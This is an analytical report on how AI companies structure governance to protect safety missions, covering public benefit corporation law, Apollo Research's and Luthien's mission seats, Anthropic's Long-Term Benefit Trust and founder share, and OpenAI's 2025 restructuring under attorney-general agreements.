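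MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was about to run short of the cash its debt agreements required. Two of its lenders, who also owned 25.5% of its common stock, offered new money in return for the right to convert about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Full conversion would have raised the lenders' stake to about 85%. Shareholders with more than half of the stock demanded a vote, which the chief executive and the company's lawyers had also recommended. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one, and shareholders with roughly 30% of the stock sued.

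Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed the case. The court held that PBC directors can't have a duty to seek only the highest price, because they have to balance several interests. The directors also qualified for the statutory protection. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent and that they couldn't show gross negligence. They criticised the committee's search for better financing but alleged nothing about whether it had informed itself about the students or the company's mission. They didn't argue that the directors had failed to balance these interests until a later brief, and that argument was too late and too vague.

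The judge left open whether, when control of a PBC changes hands, courts should check that the board's balancing was reasonable. Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into a case in which the plaintiffs conceded so much, and an appeal could still change the result. Weiss, writing before the ruling, noted that no one had reported a Delaware suit to enforce a PBC's public purpose. This case hardly counts as one, because the plaintiffs' main grievance was a bad price.

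The ruling could cost a charity money if it holds shares after a spinout. In the earlier example, the charity received $4.8 million from a $60 million sale. If the directors accept $50 million from a buyer that promises to continue the safety work, the charity receives $4 million. The charity may well prefer this, since the safety work was its purpose. But the directors could also cite the public benefit when they favour the lower bidder for other reasons, and shareholders would find that hard to disprove.

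### Research on whether companies behave differently

No study appears to have tested whether becoming a PBC changes how an AI company treats safety. Research on PBCs generally measures things that are easier to count, such as funding and survival.

Chen and Mezzanotti identified more than 6,000 PBCs registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013. Within three years of founding, 11.2% of PBC start-ups had raised venture capital, compared with 5.6% of ordinary start-ups. Among companies that both converted to the form and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted after the first investment, so their investors evidently accepted the change. Chen and Mezzanotti attribute the higher funding rate mainly to investors who care about social goals. Venture investment in local PBCs fell in states that restricted public pension funds from considering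 such goals.

These results answer Weiss's worry that unusual structures put investors off, at least for the PBC. They don't show that the companies kept their promises, and Chen and Mezzanotti caution that a PBC may in practice be run no differently from a standard company.

Staples and Sharma (2026), in *Social Mission and Startup Survival*, followed California firms from their formation in 2012 or 2013 through 2025 and found slightly lower survival among benefit corporations, the state's equivalent of public benefit corporations. These firms may have given up profit for their mission, or mission-minded founders may choose harder businesses. Any comparison of AI companies would have the same problem, because founders who choose the form probably cared more about the mission to begin with, and there are too few large AI companies to separate the effect of the form from that of the founders.

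### Cover for willing directors, or a label

*The Future or Fancy* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) describes a split between people who see public benefit corporations as a framework for reforming capitalism and critics who see them as thinly disguised profit-seeking. People in AI safety disagree similarly about whether the form protects directors who want to do the right thing or only improves the company's image.

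The argument that the form offers protection rests on the statute and now on *Drakes Landing*. A director who wants to delay a model or turn down a buyer can point to a legal duty to consider more than money. The best objection is that directors of ordinary companies already had most of this freedom, except in a sale, and that the form protects a reckless board as well as a careful one. MPower's directors won after approving a deal that could hand 85% of the company to its lenders, and the court never had to decide whether the deal was good for students. The extra freedom in a sale is still useful to a company that expects takeover offers, because a buyer can replace the whole board.

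Critics who see the form as only a label argue that little of what it requires can be enforced. The public letter against OpenAI's restructuring called a PBC's obligation to its purpose "toothless in practice". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times while warning that the company may not achieve it. Prospectuses routinely contain such warnings, but this one gives shareholders little else to hold the company to. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024), by the law professor Jens Dammann, similarly argues that the statute's default rules undermine the form's value as a commitment.

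A duty can still change what a board does even if nobody sues. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that regular reporting gives directors an occasion to review their decisions, and that choosing the form helps build a culture around the purpose. That might help a company recruit people who would object if it dropped safety work, though the evidence for this is mostly argument. *Drakes Landing* adds a more practical reason. Directors have to be informed to get the statutory protection, and the judge suggested that this means being informed about all three interests. Gibson Dunn therefore advises boards to keep a record of having considered each one. Shareholders can often inspect company records before they sue, and the judge twice noted that MPower's shareholders had not. A board with no record of discussing safety could be in trouble if a large enough shareholder inspected its records, but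 a board that recorded a discussion of the risks and released the model anyway would have little to fear from a lawsuit.

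## Board seats, share classes and trusts that protect a mission

The law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) decide most safety questions either way, so those decisions depend largely on who the directors are and who can replace them. Apollo Research, Luthien and Anthropic each made extra rules about this. The table compares their five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | What investors give up | What can end it |
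|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's mission seats | Undisclosed | A third of the board | Undisclosed |
| Luthien's Class M seat | An outside body that Luthien hasn't named | Nothing while the seat is empty | The founders, while the seat is empty |
| Luthien's founder shares | The two founders | Most of their votes | A deal with investors, or dilution of the founders to 12.5% |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees, who choose their successors | The choice of four directors out of seven | All seven founders together with a shareholder majority |
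| Anthropic's founder share | A majority of the founders | Control of most other votes | The departure of all but two founders |

### Mission directors at Apollo

Apollo Research reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for mission directors, who must be independent of the company and its funders. The board has three seats so far, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, holds the third.

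A single mission director on a board of three has a third of the votes. The other two directors can outvote the mission director, whose vote is decisive only when they disagree. Two mission directors on a board of six would also have a third of the votes. If everyone attends, a proposal needs four votes to pass, so the mission directors could block it with the support of one other director, which would produce a 3–3 tie. They would need two other directors to pass a proposal of their own.

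A board of four or five would protect Apollo's mission less well than a board of three or six. Start-ups often give a seat to the lead investor in a new round. If Apollo's next two rounds each add a director, Kokotajlo's share of the votes will fall from a third to a quarter and then to a fifth. Mission directors will have a third of the votes again only when a second one takes the sixth seat. Apollo hasn't announced any mission seats beyond that, and on a board of nine, two mission directors would have 22% of the votes.

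Access to information is probably more useful to a mission director than a vote, since one director can't veto anything alone. Directors of a Delaware company can inspect its records and normally hear about major decisions in advance, so a mission director can object in time, record a dissent or resign publicly. The charity's early donors can't do any of this.

Apollo hasn't said who appoints the mission directors or who can dismiss them. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. If a similar rule applies to Apollo, its main shareholders could replace a mission director who kept voting against them. The replacement would also have to be independent, but the shareholders could look for someone more likely to agree with them.

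### Luthien's empty seat

Luthien's charter deals with this problem by authorising a Class M director, whom a separate "Mission Guardian Entity" would elect. Luthien describes this as similar in spirit to Anthropic's trust. The seat is empty for now, which the founders say lets the structure evolve as the company grows.

This is understandable for a company with two founders and a young product. Luthien has few decisions for an outside director to supervise, and a guardian body takes time to set up. But investors who buy shares before Luthien has an outside director may resist adding one later.

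The empty seat also has less legal protection. Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on charter amendments that would take away its special rights, so a guardian body that held the Class M shares could block an amendment abolishing its seat. Until someone holds those shares, the founders could probably remove the seat through the ordinary procedure, which requires a board proposal and a shareholder vote. Their extra votes let them win the shareholder vote.

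Both founders have signed pledges, as directors and officers, that commit them to the mission. Luthien hasn't named anyone who could enforce these pledges.

### Founder shares with seven votes

Luthien's founders hold Class B shares, each with seven votes. If the founders own a fraction f of all the shares and everyone else has one vote a share, the founders' portion of the votes is

7f / (1 + 6f)

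The founders have more than half the votes whenever they hold more than 12.5% of the shares, so they can then win every ordinary vote.

| Founders' shares | Founders' votes |
|---|---|
| 80% | 96.6% |
| 40% | 82.4% |
| 20% | 63.6% |
| 12.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 43.8% |

Suppose the founders start with all the shares and the company sells 20% of itself in each funding round. With one vote a share, they would lose their majority in the fourth round, when their holding falls to 41%. If their shares carried seven votes each and investors' shares carried one, they would keep it until the tenth. Issuing shares to staff would make them lose it sooner in both cases, but few start-ups raise ten rounds.

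The arithmetic applies only if the two founders vote together. If each owns 40% of the shares, each has 48.3% of the votes, so the investors and staff, with the remaining 3.4%, decide any dispute between the founders.

Luthien describes the extra votes as "mission-protective control". They protect the mission only if the founders keep caring about it, because the founders can use the same votes to sell the company or drop the public benefit. The founders can also lose the extra votes if an investor makes one vote per share a condition of a round that the company badly needs. Luthien hasn't published a rule for what happens to the Class B shares if a founder leaves.

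An investor who owns 20% of Luthien's shares while the founders own 80% has just 3.4% of the votes. Such an investor will probably ask for a contractual veto over a sale, new senior shares or large debts. Those vetoes apply whatever the founders' motives are, so the investor could, for example, stop the founders from borrowing to get through a six-month delay for safety testing.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

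Anthropic uses both an outside body that elects directors and a founder share with extra votes, on a much larger scale. The outside body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company amended its charter at the close of its Series C funding round to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold. The aim was to have some directors answer to people with no financial interest in Anthropic, who could weigh the public's interests alongside those of the shareholders.

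Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. After the stock market listing of 19 November 2026, the trust appoints four of seven directors, according to NPR.

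The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve
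- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to the Future of Life Institute. This prevents shareholders from packing the trust, but it also leaves outsiders unable to correct it and gives Anthropic some influence over who joins.

Under the terms described in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its prospectus for the listing, the trust can elect and remove the four Class T directors. The Class T share has no right to profits and generally no other vote. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them with people who would. Like any other directors, they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so they can't simply follow the trustees'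 instructions.

If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade or replace four directors before the release date. Before the listing, the trust had a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, which gave it more time to respond but no veto.

The trust has more power over mergers and charter changes, because both need approval from the board, where the trust's directors hold a majority.

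### The founders' single share

Anthropic's founders control the election of the other three directors and most remaining shareholder votes. A company they own, the Founder LLC, holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. Public investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes on those matters.

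According to Financial Express, each founder who remains in the LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Four of the seven can therefore decide for all of them. Lichtenberg reports that if the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public investors decide.

Founder control is unusually valuable at Anthropic because the founders own so little of the company. Based on the numbers in Financial Express, they hold about 1.68 billion shares after the listing, or roughly 9% of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that chief executive Dario Amodei's stake was among the smallest of any founder-chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. The founders have also pledged to give most of their shares away. They would lose influence with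 every donation if they had only ordinary voting rights, but according to Lichtenberg, the Class F share lets a founder give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote.

Issuing more stock can't dilute the Class F share, so new investors don't weaken this arrangement. Even someone who bought every Class A share couldn't elect a director against the founders' wishes. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A but normally no votes. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A, but Class A as a whole still has only 49.9% of the votes.

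This protection weakens as founders leave. If only three remain in the LLC, two of them can direct 50.1% of the votes. The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

After the Class F share ends, the trust keeps its four seats and Class A shareholders elect the other three directors. According to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. Even a shareholder who won every vote could need up to three years to fill those three seats, and the trust's directors would still have the majority.

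### How the founders can end the trust

In the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, shareholders could overrule the trust with a large enough supermajority, and the required supermajority increased as the trust gained board seats. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything that shareholders disliked.

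The rule for ending the trust is clearer after the listing. NPR reports that it requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore save the trust by refusing, and outside investors can no longer end it by themselves. But Amodei and his co-founders run the company, so the trust is more likely to oppose their decisions than anyone else's.

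How much protection the shareholder vote adds depends on which shares count. If the Class F share counted in full, the founders would already have 50.1% and the second condition would add nothing. Critics describe an alliance of founders and employees, which suggests the founders need other holders' votes. Without the Class F share, the seven founders have about 22% of the Class A votes, so they would need holders of about another 28%.

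Anthropic created Class E shares for staff other than the founders. These shares carry votes on limited matters but no right to profits. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allocating these votes almost entirely by how many shares each employee pledges to charity, so employees who give away stock keep some influence. thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

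Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, made a similar point to NPR. He said that if the trust and the founders disagreed about whether to delay a very advanced model for more tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". The trustees would know this in advance, so they might give way before anyone called a vote.

There is still a case for having a lawful way to remove the trust if people who are incompetent or hostile to the mission take control of it. The trustees choose their own successors and lose no money if they run the company badly. According to Reuters, Anthropic says in its filing that such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Requiring all seven founders to agree is a demanding test for an emergency power. But the founders and the voting shareholders judge whether there is an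 emergency, and the same approval rule applies in an ordinary dispute about a release date.

### Why Anthropic trusts its founders, and why critics don't

In a filing covered in Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that the Founder LLC structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests and lower the share price. The seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, and some have known each other for more than a decade.

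This stability has some value. Investors can't pressure Anthropic by threatening to replace Amodei, because even together they don't have the votes. At the listing, Amodei said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure.

Critics mostly doubt that the founders would check one another. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion piece, argues that seven like-minded people are more likely to fall into groupthink than to restrain their leader. It cites former employees who found it hard to contradict the company's view on existential risk. Each founder's stake was worth around $20 billion, so all seven also have the same financial reason to want growth. Requiring four votes out of seven protects the company only if some founders are willing to disagree.

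Tallarita's other objection is that public investors can sell their shares, even though they can't outvote the founders. If a safety decision was costly, their selling would lower the share price and reduce the wealth of the founders and staff. Employees, who might have to choose between the trust and the founders, could therefore lose a lot of money.

The trust's membership is another weakness. The prospectus refers to trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four current trustees is mainly known for AI safety research. thezvi sees the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. General experience might be enough to notice a conflict of interest or a dishonest executive, but to judge whether a new model was tested adequately, the trustees would have to rely on specialists, many of whom work for Anthropic.

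A smaller concern comes from the listing rules. Because the trust has power over the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" on the Nasdaq stock exchange and doesn't need an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic used this exemption, which is meant for companies with a dominant owner, to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee. The trust is supposed to be independent of the founders, but its power over the board allowed a founder to take a formal role in choosing directors.

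Supporters can point to two decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders helped delay its wider release for several months, when they felt they were leading the field. Anthropic also resisted allowing the Pentagon to use its technology for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in February the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. Both decisions are good evidence that the founders will sometimes accept a commercial cost, but weak evidence about the trust, since it and the founders have never publicly disagreed.

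### Weiss's argument about aligned structuring

The law scholar Gad Weiss has made the most general case against relying on such structures. He uses "aligned structuring" for business structures that divide control and profits in a way meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. They usually give power to "alignment stewards", outsiders with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's trustees fit this description exactly, Apollo's mission directors fairly well, and founders with extra votes not at all.

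Weiss thinks public policy should encourage such structures only if they change what companies decide about safety and ethics, and don't do more harm than good by making it too hard to raise money and hire people. He thinks the best-known examples struggle with both conditions.

His first doubt is about informal power. A steward may control the board while investors control the money, suppliers control the computers and founders hold the knowledge. Even stewards with perfect intentions may give in if the company would otherwise fail. The best example is OpenAI in 2023. Its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back five days later, under pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and its own staff, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

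When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same couldn't happen at Anthropic. The trust could then elect only a minority of the board. It now elects the majority, and the four Class T directors could dismiss Amodei. Staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. The founders could also begin the process of ending the trust, whereas Altman had no comparable option.

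Suppliers have leverage too, even without votes. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi put Anthropic's planned cloud spending at $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, which Anthropic would have to pay even if its directors postponed a model and it didn't use the capacity. But Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and raised roughly another $107 billion around the listing. It looks able to afford a delay of a few months, and investors couldn't easily force it to release a model by withholding money. A delay of several years would be much harder to afford, since thezvi puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

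Apollo and Luthien have no such reserves. A small company that needs a new funding round every year or two must persuade investors each time. If a mission director blocks something important to those investors, the director may have to give way or see the company run out of money. Weiss's argument about informal power therefore applies more strongly to these companies than to Anthropic, although he based it on the big AI labs.

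Weiss's second doubt is about competence. Unsafe decisions sometimes come from greed, but they can also come from failing to notice a danger, and a disinterested outsider often knows less than the founders do. That fairly describes Anthropic's trustees. It fits Apollo less well, because Kokotajlo studies AI risk for a living. The difficulty at Apollo is that he has only one of the three votes.

Weiss also criticises caps on investors' profits, which OpenAI used until 2025 and which none of these three companies has announced. Large technology firms often invest to get early access to a product or to win a customer, so a cap on their returns may not change their behaviour much. Amazon and Google would still earn money from Anthropic's cloud contracts even if their shares paid nothing. Capped investors may also dislike giving up present value for uncertain future gains, including those from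 stricter safety standards.

Aligned structuring has cost companies less than Weiss expected, or at least its strongest users. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from investors who had almost no say in how it is run. Shares with unequal votes are also common now. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't mean that unequal votes improve a company, since the most sought-after companies are best able to insist on them.

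Weiss wrote that a few elite start-ups with exceptional bargaining power could bear the costs, while the median AI start-up couldn't. Apollo is a partial counterexample, because its first round was oversubscribed even though it reserved a board seat for the mission. But it chose investors who supported the mission, several of them interested in AI safety, and a minority seat takes little control away from them. Neither case is much evidence of how an ordinary fund would respond if an ordinary start-up asked it to accept a trust with a board majority.

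### What investors give up, and what the exits give back

Stronger safeguards require investors to rely more on other people's judgment. At Apollo, a coalition that includes the mission director can outvote an investor. Anthropic's public shareholders can't choose any director, stop a transaction that the founders and the trust support, or force a sale.

Investors accept a safeguard more readily when there is a way to end it, but that also limits what the safeguard can do. Luthien's founders can convert their extra votes in exchange for money, and Anthropic's founders can end the trust if enough other shareholders agree. Such an option limits a safeguard even if nobody uses it, because stewards who know about it will choose their disputes carefully.

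If the founders had to announce a vote to end the trust a year before it took effect, they could still remove incompetent trustees, but they couldn't use the vote to release a disputed model the next month. Apollo and Luthien could easily adopt a similar delay for changes to their mission seats while their investors are few and sympathetic.

It also matters whether the public learns of a change. Weiss cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as another start-up interested in such structures, because it became a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023. The Future of Life Institute records that xAI quietly ended that status in May 2024 and still claimed it in court a year later, before the change became public. As a listed company, Anthropic would have to disclose a change to its charter within days. Apollo and Luthien wouldn't have to announce one. A Delaware company must file charter amendments with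 the state, and anyone can order a copy, but a donor or customer would have to think to ask.

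## Nonprofit control of a for-profit company: OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints OpenAI's whole board and is one of the company's two largest shareholders, whereas Anthropic's trust elects most of that company's board but has no share in the profits. Until October 2025, OpenAI's investors could earn only a fixed multiple of their money, and the foundation had a claim on all profits above that ceiling. OpenAI abandoned this design after a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The written terms that resulted are the most detailed public account of how a charity should control an AI company.

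### The capped-profit design

OpenAI's mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Whoever owned such a system could become enormously rich, and the 2019 structure capped investors' and employees' returns so that most of that wealth would go to the charity.

The charity's board could also direct how managers ran the new company. OpenAI had excluded AGI from its commercial deals, including Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, and reserved it for the charity to govern, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, the coalition that published the open letter against the restructuring.

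Suppose the first round had raised $100 million and the company never took money from anyone else. With returns capped at 100 times their investment, those investors could collect at most $10 billion. If the company paid out $8 billion over its lifetime, they would get all of it and the charity nothing. If it paid out $100 billion, they would get $10 billion and the charity $90 billion. The cap would therefore reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI became extremely profitable.

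The actual sums are harder to work out because OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples in later rounds but never published them. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* (2026) reports that Microsoft's profits were capped at 100 times its initial investment of $1 billion. Microsoft alone could therefore have collected $100 billion before the charity had any claim on Microsoft's share of the profits. By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion.

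### Why investors objected

A 100-fold cap on returns would hardly have mattered to late investors. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, so a hundredfold gain would have made it worth $15.7 trillion, about half of annual US output. The lower caps in later rounds and the unusual contracts could have cost them much more.

Before the change, investors held convertible interest rights instead of ordinary shares. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times, explains that accounting rules treated these rights as a debt, which OpenAI had to revalue upwards as it became more valuable. That produced a charge of roughly $30 billion in 2025, most of the year's $39 billion net loss. A company that hopes to list its shares doesn't want to report losses caused by its own rising value. Caps that differed between funding rounds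 would also have made it difficult to trade all stakes as a single kind of share.

By late 2024 investors could insist that OpenAI become a more conventional company. It raised $6.6 billion that autumn on the condition that the money would turn into debt if it did not restructure. The charity's directors then had to decide what the charity should accept in exchange for its rights, knowing that OpenAI might owe the $6.6 billion if the restructuring failed.

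### Control on paper and in practice

The board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 had already shown how weak its legal power was in a crisis. The directors said he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody had the legal right to overrule them, including Microsoft, which had no seat on the board. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and the board reinstated him. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

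The board might have held out longer with a respected successor ready and a clearer public explanation. The 2025 restructuring left the company just as dependent on its staff, so a future board that dismissed a popular chief executive would face the same threat of mass resignations.

### The plan to end charity control, and its reversal

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The charity would exchange its rights for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire staff for projects in health care, education and science. The plan gave it no role in AI safety. News reports put its future stake at about $30 billion. The coalition calculates that this would be between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

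OpenAI argued that this would leave the charity with far more money than its donors had given. Critics replied that the charity existed to oversee AGI, and that a large grant budget was no substitute for that oversight. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2024 that the charity's control was valuable in itself, so the charity should be compensated for it on top of its share of profits. She also doubted that money could replace that control.

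Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began a review on 9 October 2024, after news of a likely conversion. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the deal. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, investigated at the same time.

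In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied on 15 May in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, accusing the petitioners of advancing "serious misconceptions". It had already conceded the main point on 5 May, when it announced that the charity would keep control of the new PBC, though the profit caps would still go. Jennings's office says that decision followed prompting by both attorneys general. The attorneys general were also the only critics who could easily have blocked the deal in court, so their pressure probably mattered more than the public letters.

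The remaining negotiations were over money and powers. In September the board's chair, Taylor (2025), said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the charity's stake would exceed $100 billion. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. Neither endorsed the price or the structure as the best available.

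| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control | Could manage the company directly | Votes of a minority shareholder | Appoints and removes directors, and can halt releases |
| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance them | Mission alone on safety and security, balancing elsewhere |
| Charity's financial claim | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Shares reportedly worth $30 billion | 26% of the shares, plus a right to more |
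| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the charity | No special role | No special role |

### What the Foundation gave up and what it got

How good a bargain this was depends on the caps, which OpenAI has never disclosed. Investors had put in roughly $20 billion by the end of 2024, counting only Microsoft's money and the autumn funding round. If their average cap had been 50 times their investment, they could have collected $1 trillion before any excess went to the charity. The table compares that guess with the $10 billion cap from the earlier example and with the stake the Foundation now holds.

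| Total paid to all owners | Charity's part if the caps add up to $10 billion | Charity's part if the caps add up to $1 trillion | Charity's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $90 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $1 trillion | $990 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.99 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If the caps total $1 trillion, the charity's old claim is worth more than its new 26% stake only if OpenAI pays out more than about $1.35 trillion. The charity exchanged most of the gain from an enormous success for a large share of an ordinary one. That may be sensible for a charity that wants to make grants soon, but the caps were meant for an enormous success, and the public would now get much less from one. This comparison leaves out the charity's reported 2% under the old terms, its right to further shares, and later dilution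 of the 26% stake.

When the deal closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. The right to further shares is a warrant, which lets its holder buy shares later at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" in that case but hasn't published the number of shares.

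Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. The risk is real but probably smaller than it sounds, because the payment depends on the share price in 2040, which would fall if an early release caused a disaster. The Foundation's 26% stake is a stronger incentive to favour speed, because its value changes with every funding round.

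The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), this control lasts as long as the Foundation keeps those shares, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up. The memorandum sets no minimum holding of ordinary shares, so the Foundation could apparently sell much of its 26% stake to pay for grants and still appoint every director.

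According to the coalition, the Foundation is not the only party that can remove directors. Holders of two-thirds of the shares can also do so, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes are proportional to ownership, the other shareholders had 74% of the votes at the closing, so holders of about nine-tenths of their shares, including Microsoft, would have had to vote together. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. Investors could still use the rule to punish a director who has cost them a great deal of money.

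OpenAI also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, amend its governance guidelines, or create most kinds of new shares that can vote for directors. These approvals are the Foundation's best protection against gradually losing control.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

Bonta's memorandum is a six-page contract of 28 numbered paragraphs, signed on behalf of the state and the charity. Delaware secured similar commitments.

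On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, and the contract expressly bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a model that could break into poorly defended networks, the board would have to ignore the $200 million cost of a delay. It could still release the model if it honestly believed this served humanity, for instance by helping defenders find weak points.

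The clause also applies to the Foundation's own financial interest, since the Foundation is a shareholder. If halting a release cut the share price by a tenth, its $200 billion holding would lose $20 billion in value, twenty times what the Foundation planned to give away in a year. Its directors are not allowed to consider this loss when they decide on safety, although they would almost certainly know about it.

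Outside safety and security, the usual PBC balancing applies. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what it counts as safety and security. Releasing a dangerous model clearly qualifies, but lobbying against a safety law or signing a military contract might not. The coalition regrets that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models and can order precautions, including stopping a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company must also sign an agreement giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

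The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. In *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable purpose, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and caused other delays by asking for more data. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and adds that Kolter reported no resistance. This is the best evidence that the committee's power works. Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and the 2024 document that defines its authority is still unpublished.

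**Board independence.** Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they aren't employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The company's own board decides who meets this test. Its committees on audit, pay and nominations may contain only independent directors.

The company must provide the Foundation with staff, technology and research access without charge, as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, this lets the Foundation oversee the company even if it lacks the money to do so itself.

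**Continuing oversight.** The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware's statute requires of a PBC. Senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to study such a change at the Foundation's expense.

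The notice period doesn't give Bonta a veto. To stop a proposed change, he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court, and 21 days is a short time to prepare a case about the control of a trillion-dollar company. The contract is still stronger than most promises in this field, because a San Francisco court can enforce it and OpenAI can't end it without the state's consent.

OpenAI also promised that the company's mission would stay the same as the Foundation's, and that the company would publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping another safety-conscious project if it comes close to AGI first. The coalition welcomed this but pointed out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it probably doesn't bind the company.

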